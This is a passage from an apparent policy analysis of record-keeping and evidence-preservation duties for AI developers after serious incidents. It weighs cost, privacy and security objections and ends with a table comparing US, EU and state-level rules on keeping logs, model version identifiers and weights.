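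Market pressure may not be enough to make developers keep these records, because the company that suffers the damage often has no contract with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, could not have asked OpenAI in advance to log its test agents. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that even a customer's contract may not mention help with forensic investigations. *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems* (Scanlon, 2026) argues that regulators should ensure that investigators can examine AI systems and that companies prepare to preserve evidence before they need it.

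Opponents of the state laws object to the cost. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that SB 53 would make developers spend significant time and resources on hypothetical risks. The cost of a record-keeping duty would depend heavily on what developers had to keep. Storing identifiers and a few archived builds costs little, but small companies would struggle to keep every old build ready to run.

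Privacy is a better objection, because the law often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The lawyers in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile the new federal practices with these deletion duties before an incident happens. Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with a privacy law. A recordkeeping duty limited to identifiers, settings and digests would avoid most of this conflict but preserve less evidence.

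Requiring companies to keep weights also creates more copies that somebody could steal. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, which suggests how much work protecting them takes. Letting outsiders examine the systems adds to the risk. The head of the Chamber of Progress complained that Illinois would force companies to "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". Both points are reasons not to require companies to keep every checkpoint, but they are much weaker objections to keeping the few builds involved in a serious incident, encrypted and offline, until the investigation ends.

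Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. A 2024 law requiring build records might well have specified OpenAI's system fingerprint, which OpenAI has since deprecated. The EU's definition of a serious incident already fits general-purpose models badly. NIST is still developing its technical guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said AI incidents are hard to reproduce and detailed records of deployed models are important. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may update its log management guide to cover a model's life cycle, provenance and forensic evidence.

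A law can avoid this problem by stating what a company must be able to show and leaving the format to technical standards. It could require a provider to be able to identify, for a fixed period, the build that answered any given request, and to preserve that build once the provider learns of a serious incident. A provider could meet the first requirement with a private table and a digest for each build. This would cost little, expose little personal data and still work if the log format changed. It would also supply the one record that customers cannot create for themselves. None of the legal and guidance instruments in the table clearly requires such a record.

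| Instrument | Who has to comply | From when | Must the record identify the model version? | Must anyone keep logs or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Nobody; aimed at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Published 16 October 2026 | Not expressly, but recovery starts from verified weights | Recommended for both, as far as the investigation needs them |
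| Justice Department memorandum | Nobody; affects companies under federal investigation | 3 December 2026 | No | No, but prosecutors may ask why records are missing |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | In the technical documentation, but not expressly in each log entry | Logs for at least six months; weights no |
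| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates | Not expressly | No fixed period; no changes that could affect the investigation before informing the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Not expressly | Documentation of serious incidents, with no set period |
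| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | On signing | Name, plus a hash or web address where appropriate | Incident documentation for five years; weights no |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | No | No, except the full text of redacted safety documents for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | Not in LaRoche's account | No duty to keep incident evidence, according to LaRoche |
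| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | Not in LaRoche's account | No duty to keep incident evidence, according to LaRoche; annual audits for the largest developers |
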